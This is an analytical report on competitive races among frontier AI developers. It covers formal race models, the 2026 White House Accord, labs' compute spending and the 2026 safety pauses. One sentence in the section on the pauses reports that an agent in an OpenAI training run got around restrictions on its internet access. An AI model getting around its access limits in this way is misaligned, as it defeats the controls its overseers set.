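The effect shrinks in this way because danger is the labs' only reason to limit research. In a patent race, firms hold back because research is expensive. Gan's labs already own their chips, and their payoff does not include the revenue they lose by taking chips from customers. If AI were perfectly safe, they would all put 95 percent of their chips into research, with or without rivals. The 55 months are therefore a poor guide to how a safe but unhurried industry would behave.

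Leaving out revenue is a serious flaw. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so moving a chip to research probably costs it sales. Those lost sales would discourage research with or without a race. But research also produces the models that customers pay for, so it is hard to say which way including revenue would change the result.

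In this model, racing also cannot attract new investment, because each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. In the 55-month scenario with no reward for speed, the stock of chips would grow more than 500-fold. Investors might not pay for that if labs were in no hurry. If a race raises total spending as well as the research share, Gan's estimate leaves out part of the race's effect.

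The model shows that a fairly mild reward for speed could make labs much faster if they would otherwise slow down for safety. It can't show that competition has tripled the speed of any real lab. It also doesn't cover the years before AI can automate machine learning engineering, a milestone that median forecasts by members of the AI Futures Project place between 2027 and 2030.

### Publication, restraint and the White House Accord

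Gan also considers what happens if every lab publishes its capability findings at once. The labs then all work from the same frontier. None can get ahead, and research by any lab adds to the danger at every lab, so both reasons for excessive haste disappear. The labs choose the same average research share as under the common rule, 0.06 percent, and take 69 months.

This result covers only the effect of publication on incentives. Gan assumes that the shared frontier advances with the average of the labs' research shares, so three labs that pool their findings progress no faster than one lab alone. In practice, pooling could speed them up by letting them avoid repeating each other's work and build on each other's ideas. Labs would also publish with delays, keep some research secret and reveal findings to foreign rivals.

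A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, because they have one fewer serious rival to beat. By the arrival formula, they finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If the prize were smaller, rivals could even speed up in response to a modest slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus in the industry that AI may soon need to slow down but that no single lab can risk going first.

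On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

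The accord is voluntary, with no penalties or limit on speed. Each lab in Gan's model would therefore gain as much as before by hurrying, and the race would continue at the same pace. The signatories wrote that turning their commitments into law may make sense over time, but such a law would still let each lab choose its speed.

More safety work could make the labs faster. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, research would become less dangerous, so each month of delay would prevent less harm. Racing labs would then raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which would shorten the takeoff period to about 16 months. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, but it would be 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

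However, the model does not include the audits. The companies promised to fix the problems their auditors find, and a lab that had to stop training while it fixed them would slow down. Whether that happens depends on how strictly the companies apply commitments they wrote themselves.

One of the AI Futures Project's proposals is closer to Gan's common rule. It would require each American lab to use at least 70 percent of its compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. Gan's formula gives a takeoff period of about 33 months for a 5 percent share. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, which shortens the period to about 28 months.

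### Other models of AI races

Other formal models differ on what developers do when they race, and in some, the developers do no extra research. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential example. In the version restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each firm has a given level of capability and chooses only how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. The firm with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. When one firm cuts safety, the others have reason to do the same.

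Everything in that model happens in a single step, so it has no research budget or arrival date. In it, competition lowers safety, but the model doesn't cover whether competition also speeds up research. A follow-up, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined races in which a small lead does more to decide the winner, which corresponds to a higher κ in Gan's model. Under most parameter values, these races were at least as dangerous as those in which a small lead matters less. Learning about a rival's capabilities could reduce the danger if the developers turned out to be far apart in capability, or increase it if they turned out to be close.

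*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two competitors gain knowledge by chance and decide in each period whether to use the technology now or wait until they understand it better. They can also choose a more capable but more dangerous version. A player can therefore use the technology sooner without learning any faster. This matters for forecasts of human-level AI because a race might lead developers to release a system sooner even if it didn't speed up algorithmic progress.

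In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed and less into safety, which raises both the speed of research and the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier. The paper treats those resources as given, though, so it doesn't explain whether a race would lead investors to provide more.

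*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above it. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Development itself costs nothing.

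Whether the firms race depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises the danger they face if both go at full speed from the threshold. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. Between these limits, either behaviour can persist. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Firms that race in this example move twice as fast as firms that keep pace with safety, but only because Fudenberg and Koh set the speed of safety progress at half the maximum.

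Rivalry is to blame for the extra speed mainly when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. In that range, both firms would earn more by going slower, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, if the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both keep pace with safety.

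Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than Gan about voluntary restraint because the firms in their model can see and respond to each other's choices. Gan's labs choose a research share only once, so a lab that breaks a pledge gains a lead and its rivals can't respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may hold back because it knows that if it races, the other will too. This threat is weaker when firms keep new models secret, since a firm can then build a longer lead before its rival notices. If the effective hazard is in the middle range and never rises as high as (1 − g)α, restraint lasts only if firms reveal their new models soon enough.

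## What AI developers spend on research, and how much of it rivalry explains

Gan assumed that a racing lab puts half of its computing power into capabilities research. Outsiders can now compare that assumption with Anthropic's accounts, because on October 26, 2026, the company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it needs before it can sell shares to the public. OpenAI has so far filed only a confidential prospectus, so estimates of its spending rely on press reports and outside calculations.

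### Anthropic's accounts

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion they cost in the first half of 2025. Anthropic does not give a separate figure for research compute, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates it by subtraction. Running Claude cost $2.38 billion for paying customers and at most $640 million for free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

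| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14x |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4x |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9x |

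Research and internal use made up about two-thirds of the bill, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. Some of this was safety research, and some was staff using Claude for ordinary office work. But much of the internal use probably counts as research too. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

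Research and development as a whole, which also includes researchers' pay, grew about fivefold. The published accounts show revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, which imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost another $3.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That leaves $11.4 billion for research and administration together, so research and development probably cost between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion in six months.

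Anthropic updated its accounts a week later. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year. About $9.9 billion of that came in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined. Research effort probably grew less than this increase suggests, because part of it reflects higher prices. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts.

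Spending has grown just as steeply over the longer term. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and its growth since then at about 4x a year, compared with 3x a year at OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Before those accounts came out, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Those estimates add up to $6.8 billion, which is slightly too low, but the research share of 60 percent falls between the shares for the two half-years in the table.

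### OpenAI and two Chinese developers

The best breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is still an estimate for 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year. About $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI originally estimated that OpenAI spent roughly another $2 billion on serving customers in 2024, which would make research about 70 percent of the total compute spending.

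OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. It has also raised its planned spending through 2030 to around $750 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. None of these totals separates spending on research from spending on serving customers. The research share may well have fallen, because more than 1.2 billion people now use ChatGPT each week and most of them pay nothing.

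Denain and Wu also studied two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million, together about 7 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Final training runs took an estimated 22.6 percent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

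Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive on whether followers spend relatively less on experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's share seems to fit that idea, but it drops to about 12 percent without the company's video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

### Why capital spending overstates research

The largest figures in the news are for capital spending. According to Understanding AI (2026), Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had capital spending of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months, their capital spending came to 2.3 percent of American GDP. Analysts expect capital spending of well over $1 trillion in 2027.

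Only a small part of this spending goes to research on better AI. The five companies sell computing power to other businesses and run AI inside their own products, and Epoch AI notes that the top AI labs do not use much of the world's AI compute. Some of the money goes to data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than to chips, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

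Anthropic's compute cost about $9.9 billion in the same quarter, and OpenAI's compute commitment for the year averages about $12.5 billion a quarter. Together, these are about a tenth of the $230 billion. If two-thirds of their compute went to research, research would account for about $15 billion, or 6.5 percent of the $230 billion.

This comparison is rough, partly because a company that buys chips usually records the full price as capital spending at once, while Anthropic pays for most of its chips gradually, through rent. Google and Meta also do frontier research in their own data centres and don't publish the cost of that research. Adding the labs' bills to the capital spending would count some chips twice, since Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

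### Other reasons to spend more

A developer without rivals might also have spent far more on AI in 2026 than in 2025. Its customers would have wanted more, its researchers would have expected larger models to work better, and investors might have offered it the money.

The most obvious explanation is revenue from customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its compute bill grew less than fourfold, so the bill went from twice its revenue to 55 percent of it. Understanding AI concludes that revenue has also more than kept pace with investment across the industry, citing an estimate that AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year before.

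However, Anthropic had to order most of its computing power before the customers arrived. It tells investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025 it ordered much of the capacity it used in early 2026. Its revenue for the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion. It was betting on expected demand, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that such a bet could bankrupt the company if revenue grew 5x a year instead of 10x.

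Customer demand also can't directly explain why Anthropic's research compute grew about twice as fast as the compute that served customers. If spending on training, research and internal use had grown only as fast as spending on paid serving, it would have been about $2.8 billion in the first half of 2026 instead of $5.9 billion. Rivalry might explain the difference of about $3.1 billion. However, if the same spending had grown as fast as revenue, it would have been almost $17 billion. By that comparison, Anthropic's research spending was low, and there is no extra spending for rivalry to explain. The accounts alone don't show which comparison is right.

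They are more informative about what research cost Anthropic in lost sales. Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue on average, yet the company used about two-thirds of its compute for other things. An extra dollar spent on serving would probably have brought in less, but should still have been very profitable. A lab that gives up such sales must expect a large reward from research, either from better products later or from staying ahead of rivals.

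In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI until the process sustains itself. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is close to the belief that drives a race, because a developer that closed the loop first might improve too fast for anyone else to catch up.

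Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the prospectus also lists intense competition and a shortage of computing power as major risks. This is much weaker evidence, because companies routinely list every risk they can think of before selling shares, and Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages.

OpenAI gave investors a different reason for its spending in an April 2026 memo, described in wallstreet-online's *KI-Wettrennen eskaliert*. It argued that a shortage of compute now limited what it could sell, which was why its claimed clear lead over Anthropic in computing power mattered. It put its capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, against an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, and its target for 2030 at about 30. It described Anthropic's earlier caution as a failure to foresee demand. The memo shows that OpenAI was watching its rival closely, but it was also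 a pitch to investors and is mainly about meeting customer demand.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, then rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. By November, its purchase and lease commitments together totaled about $895 billion. OpenAI's lead may have encouraged this, but Anthropic needed more chips whatever its rivals did, because excess demand had caused outages in its service.

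Cheap capital has made this spending possible, but it doesn't explain why developers chose to spend on research. At the end of September, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

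Some AI developers are finding it harder to fund their spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital than their operations bring in, and they have turned to lenders and shareholders for the rest. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. If developers keep raising their research budgets while capital gets scarcer, cheap money will look like a less important cause of the increases.

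Investors may also be paying for the race itself. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said that Anthropic "is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". If shareholders believe that one developer will win most of the market, rivalry raises spending by making capital cheaper, so the effects of rivalry and cheaper capital can't be fully separated.

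Revenue also depends partly on how a developer's models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly. Developers must therefore keep improving their models to keep their customers, but most of this pressure comes from ordinary competition rather than a race to human-level AI.

Customer demand is probably enough to explain most of the growth in total compute since 2024. Rivalry more plausibly explains part of how developers divide compute between research and serving customers, since Anthropic gave up profitable sales to do research. We can still only guess how much of that part comes from a race to human-level AI and how much from wanting to have the best product next year.

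### What companies did after a rival's release

If rivalry drives spending, developers should spend more after a competitor's success. Several episodes since 2022 loosely fit that prediction, but in most of them developers changed their priorities or release dates first.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, surprised Google. The New York Times reported the next month that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to AI products. In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The capital spending of Alphabet, Google's parent, barely rose at first, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, then jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024. Google could still have moved people and chips from other work to AI research in 2023.

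DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model on January 20, 2025, and the model performed close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that having a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Companies announced large spending plans that winter, at least one of them before R1. On January 3, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year.

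Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, prompted a "red alert" at OpenAI. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief of applications, confirmed the alert but denied that the company had sped up its next models, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Even if Simo was wrong and Gemini 3 brought the release forward, most of the research must already have been finished. The alert also can't explain the tens of billions of dollars that OpenAI had already committed to computing infrastructure.

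Meta is the clearest case of a company spending more because it had fallen behind. Its Llama models lagged the rest of the industry. According to Daily Sabah's *Meta claims reaching AI 'frontier' with release of 2 new models*, Meta invested $14 billion in the start-up Scale AI in June 2025 and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI division. It also recruited star researchers on multimillion-dollar salaries. In July 2026 Meta expected its AI-related investment to reach as much as $145 billion for the year.

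The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) describes all this as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order of events supports that account, as does Lerner's finding that disk-drive makers innovated more when they were behind. But Meta also wanted a source of revenue besides advertising, and it could have pursued that goal without a race. When Meta released its Muse Wonder models on October 12, 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had caught up and was already working on the next step. So far, catching up has not made Meta less willing to spend.

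Leaders behave similarly, at least in what they say. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, called being at the frontier "priority zero" in an interview summarised in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). In July, Alphabet raised its planned 2026 spending on infrastructure and related work from $190 billion to around $205 billion. Google Cloud's customers also use this infrastructure, so the goal of being at the frontier can't explain the whole increase.

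Companies responding to a rival have a reason to change release dates first, because they can move a launch by weeks, while new data centres take years to build. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg sped up the launch of Meta's Muse app in September 2026 because of the popularity of Instinct, a start-up. An earlier launch like that is not evidence of faster research.

### The pauses of 2026

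Several developers paused at least part of their work in 2026, so fear of falling behind does not always prevent them from pausing.

OpenAI went furthest, pausing for two weeks in August some of the training that prepares its latest models for release and holding back its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 2, The Tribune quoted Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had been slowing later models "as needed" for safety work (*Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman*). After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

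Two other developers slowed different parts of their work, and all three companies gave safety or security as the reason. Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and had not first asked everyone else to do the same.

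These pauses are evidence against the strongest claims about racing. They show that a developer can interrupt important work for weeks when it sees a danger in its own systems, even if its rivals haven't promised to stop too, but not that it would give up its place at the frontier. All the pauses were limited in scope or time, and a few weeks matter much less than the three years by which Gan's labs slow down when speed brings no reward.

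OpenAI's rivals did not visibly wait for it, either. Google announced the first of its Gemini 4 models on September 30, and Meta released Muse Wonder less than two weeks later. But these models were probably close to finished when OpenAI announced its pause, so their release is little evidence of whether Google or Meta slowed their research, and neither company had much reason to tell its competitors if it did.

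In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. OpenAI doesn't quantify this disadvantage, and having just slowed down, it would benefit from a rule that slowed its rivals. Still, a developer in a race would be expected to reason this way. The statement also says that OpenAI wants many companies to succeed and doesn't want a race with a single winner.

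Amodei made the best-known appeal for a general slowdown in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay was published.

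This is consistent with the models in which each developer would rather slow down with the others than alone, though critics could call it hypocrisy. Of the three proposals, the evaluators would also burden companies least, since they need not slow research at all. In Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went somewhat further and called for voluntary slowdowns as well as international coordination. Zuckerberg disagreed with the premise and argued that each lab should be responsible for the safety of its own models.

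A pause also reduces spending less than it reduces research effort. Most of Anthropic's large contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the chips, and during a pause a developer can use its chips to serve customers or do safety research. The companies' total compute bills could therefore keep rising through a slowdown.

### Public money and rivalry between states

Governments have much smaller AI research budgets than the companies do, even though they talk about AI as a contest between the United States and China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, warned that China could overtake the United States. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Federal budgets instead stayed at a few billion dollars a year through the middle of the decade. If they are still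 at that level, Anthropic now spends more on compute in a quarter than the government spends on civilian AI research in a year.

China's public spending is harder to measure because local governments and state-backed funds provide much of it. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that the government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, far less than the tens of billions some American commentators had claimed. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. It buys stakes in companies over several years, so it can't be compared directly with an annual research budget. The public figures for both China and the United States leave out military and secret spending.

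Chinese companies also have much less to spend. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The developers closest to Anthropic in budget and capability are American, so fear of China is unlikely to be the main reason for Anthropic's yearly research budget. China may matter more to the decision not to slow down, because a rule that slowed only American labs would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

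Rivalry between states can also raise research spending without appearing in any public budget. A government that wants to stay ahead can approve power plants and data centres faster, buy AI services for its armed forces, or decline to limit how fast companies develop new models. The companies then pay for the extra research themselves and don't record it separately from research they would have done anyway.

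## What the extra money buys: researchers, experiments and AI labour

A developer that doubles its research budget will usually get less than twice the research effort. Some of the money goes to higher pay and more expensive chips, and much of the new computing power arrives a year or more later. A race makes this worse because developers that raise their budgets at the same time bid against each other for people and equipment.

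### From dollars to effort

Besides adjusting spending for prices, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth in effort from the inputs themselves. They take the average growth of all the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

Here g is a growth rate and S is a share of spending. L stands for human researchers, E for experiment compute (computing power for testing ideas) and K for the compute that runs AI systems doing research.

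The weights rest on the assumption that labs divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on compute adds as much to research effort as the last dollar spent on staff. If compute then takes two-thirds of the budget, 1 percent more compute raises effort by two-thirds of a percent.

Suppose a lab spends $2 billion a year on experiment compute and $1 billion on researchers, and a race leads it to double both. Its rivals do the same, so a researcher now costs 60 percent more and an hour of chip time costs 10 percent more. The lab can afford 1.25 times as many researchers (2 / 1.6) and 1.82 times as much compute (2 / 1.1). For changes this large, the shares become exponents:

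1.25^(1/3) × 1.82^(2/3) = 1.60

Effort rises by 60 percent. If the lab hired nobody and spent the whole extra $1 billion on raises for its existing staff, effort would still rise by 49 percent, because most of the budget goes to compute.

The two-to-one split is realistic. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up between 59 and 75 percent of OpenAI's research spending. The lower figure compares $1 billion of research compute with $700 million of salaries in OpenAI's 2024 budget. The higher figure leaves out staff who don't do research, but adds the value of shares given to researchers and a wider range of research costs. Denain and Wu's estimate of about $5 billion for research compute in 2024 suggests even 75 percent may be too low. With a compute share of 85 percent, effort in the example would rise by 72 percent.

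This method fails when a lab can't buy as much of something as it wants. During a chip shortage, a lab may spend only two-thirds of its budget on compute because it can't buy more, and an extra chip is then worth more to it than that share implies. Converting spending into research effort is also hard, because no existing price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall rapidly and wages don't. So even Anthropic's detailed accounts aren't enough to work out how fast its research effort grew.

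### Higher pay for the same scientists

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) is the best-known study of research money turning into higher pay. It used a large household survey to see how scientists' wages changed when US federal research spending rose. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists. Much of the extra money therefore went into higher wages, especially for people in defence-related jobs, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers.

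According to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raises. That makes it less likely that pay was rising across all fields of engineering.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government funding produces may be 30 to 50 percent too high, so a programme credited with 100 units of extra research may have produced only 67 to 77. The funding also raised costs for companies that received none of it. Computer makers, for example, had to pay their electrical engineers more, so some of the government's research came at the expense of theirs.

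In AI, a given pay rise should waste less of the budget, because salaries are a smaller part of it. But the supply of researchers is probably even less flexible in the short run. Few have worked on very large training runs, and only a handful of companies can provide that experience.

The competition for those few researchers became public in June 2025, when Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, by raising its offer to about $250 million over four years. Developers also had to pay more to keep their own staff. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

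Such pay can be worthwhile for the company even without a race. A researcher who cut the compute Anthropic needed for research and internal use by 1 percent, with the same results, would have saved it at least $59 million in the first half of 2026. Good judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable as compute budgets grow, so top researchers' pay would probably have risen anyway. A race gives companies another reason to pay well, because they also want to stop rivals from getting the same people.

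### Poached staff and new staff

When one lab hires from another, total research effort hardly changes at first. In January 2026, for example, two experienced researchers, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up they had helped found, and returned to OpenAI. Total effort may still rise if people who move get more chips, or fall for a while if their old teams have to start again. Poaching can also bring human-level AI closer by concentrating good researchers at the lab that is already ahead.

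To increase the total number of researchers substantially, developers have to recruit people from other kinds of work. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train enough of them. A race among AI developers likewise increases demand before supply. A doctorate takes about five years, so if human-level AI is only a few years away, most of the extra researchers will have to come from fields such as software, physics and finance, where people already know the mathematics or the programming.

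Many people have joined frontier AI labs. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew by about 2.3x a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 2x to 3x a year across frontier labs. Many of the new staff must have come from outside these labs, which couldn't all have grown this fast just by hiring from each other.

These figures probably overstate the growth in useful research labour because they include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. They also leave out the loss to universities when an academic joins a lab, which matters because OpenAI's work often builds on academic research. New staff may also be less able than the early ones. It is hard to believe that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, but Tadepalli points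 out that the standard economic model of research implies this.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew by about 3.7x a year. With their figures and two-thirds of the weight on compute, the formula for effort gives growth in research effort of about 3.2x a year, close to the 3x that Cunningham and colleagues assume for frontier labs in general. However, the compute figure measures dollars rather than chips, so if prices fell, effort grew faster. The 3.2x estimate also includes growth that would have happened without a race.

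### Waiting for chips, memory and power

More researchers are of limited use without enough compute to test their ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI guest post by a University of Chicago researcher, describes a review of past work that found the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Researchers couldn't work them out at small scale and then scale them up. The review combined a reading of the literature with small tests, so it doesn't rule out future exceptions.

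A developer can raise salaries quickly, but getting more chips depends on a long chain of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In October 2025, SK Hynix said that customers had already bought all the memory it would make in 2026. New factories take years to build, so in the meantime a bigger order mostly raises the price or takes chips from another buyer.

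The chips then need a building and electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that power had become a bigger problem than chips, and that his company could end up with chips in storage that it couldn't plug in. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects lost this way over three years were worth $85 billion, little more than a third of what five technology companies spent on capital in the third quarter of 2026.

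Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it doubled its orders today, most of the extra chips would arrive in late 2027 or 2028. Until then, it would have to get more out of chips that already exist.

A lab can also get more chips by renting them at short notice, which costs much more, or by taking over a weaker rival's. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, xAI couldn't make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and is handing it to Anthropic. Like hiring a rival's researchers, this doesn't increase the total supply, but Anthropic may get more research out of the chips than xAI did. The top labs can also outbid other users, since they use only a small part of the world's AI compute, so their research can grow faster than the total supply of chips for some time.

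The quickest option is to move chips from serving customers to research. Suppose a lab uses two-thirds of its compute for research, roughly as Anthropic does, and shifts half of the rest to research. Its research compute rises by 25 percent, but with compute weighted at two-thirds and no new staff, research effort rises by only 16 percent. The lab also gives up a large part of its sales, which help pay for next year's chips, so it can't do this for long unless investors replace the lost revenue. A company that uses most of its compute to serve customers could increase its research effort much more in the same way.

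### Running AI researchers

A developer can now also turn compute into research work by running more copies of its own AI model. A researcher describes a task, and an AI agent writes the code, starts the experiment, checks the output and reports back. If the developer has spare chips, it can add agents within minutes, without the delays of hiring.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share was at most 1 percent in January, since it can't exceed 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think labs probably still spend little of their research budgets on AI labour compared with staff and experiments, but they found no published figures for that spending.

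Anthropic has published more about the work itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* sets out the main levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
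| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole job, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use, with no human involved |

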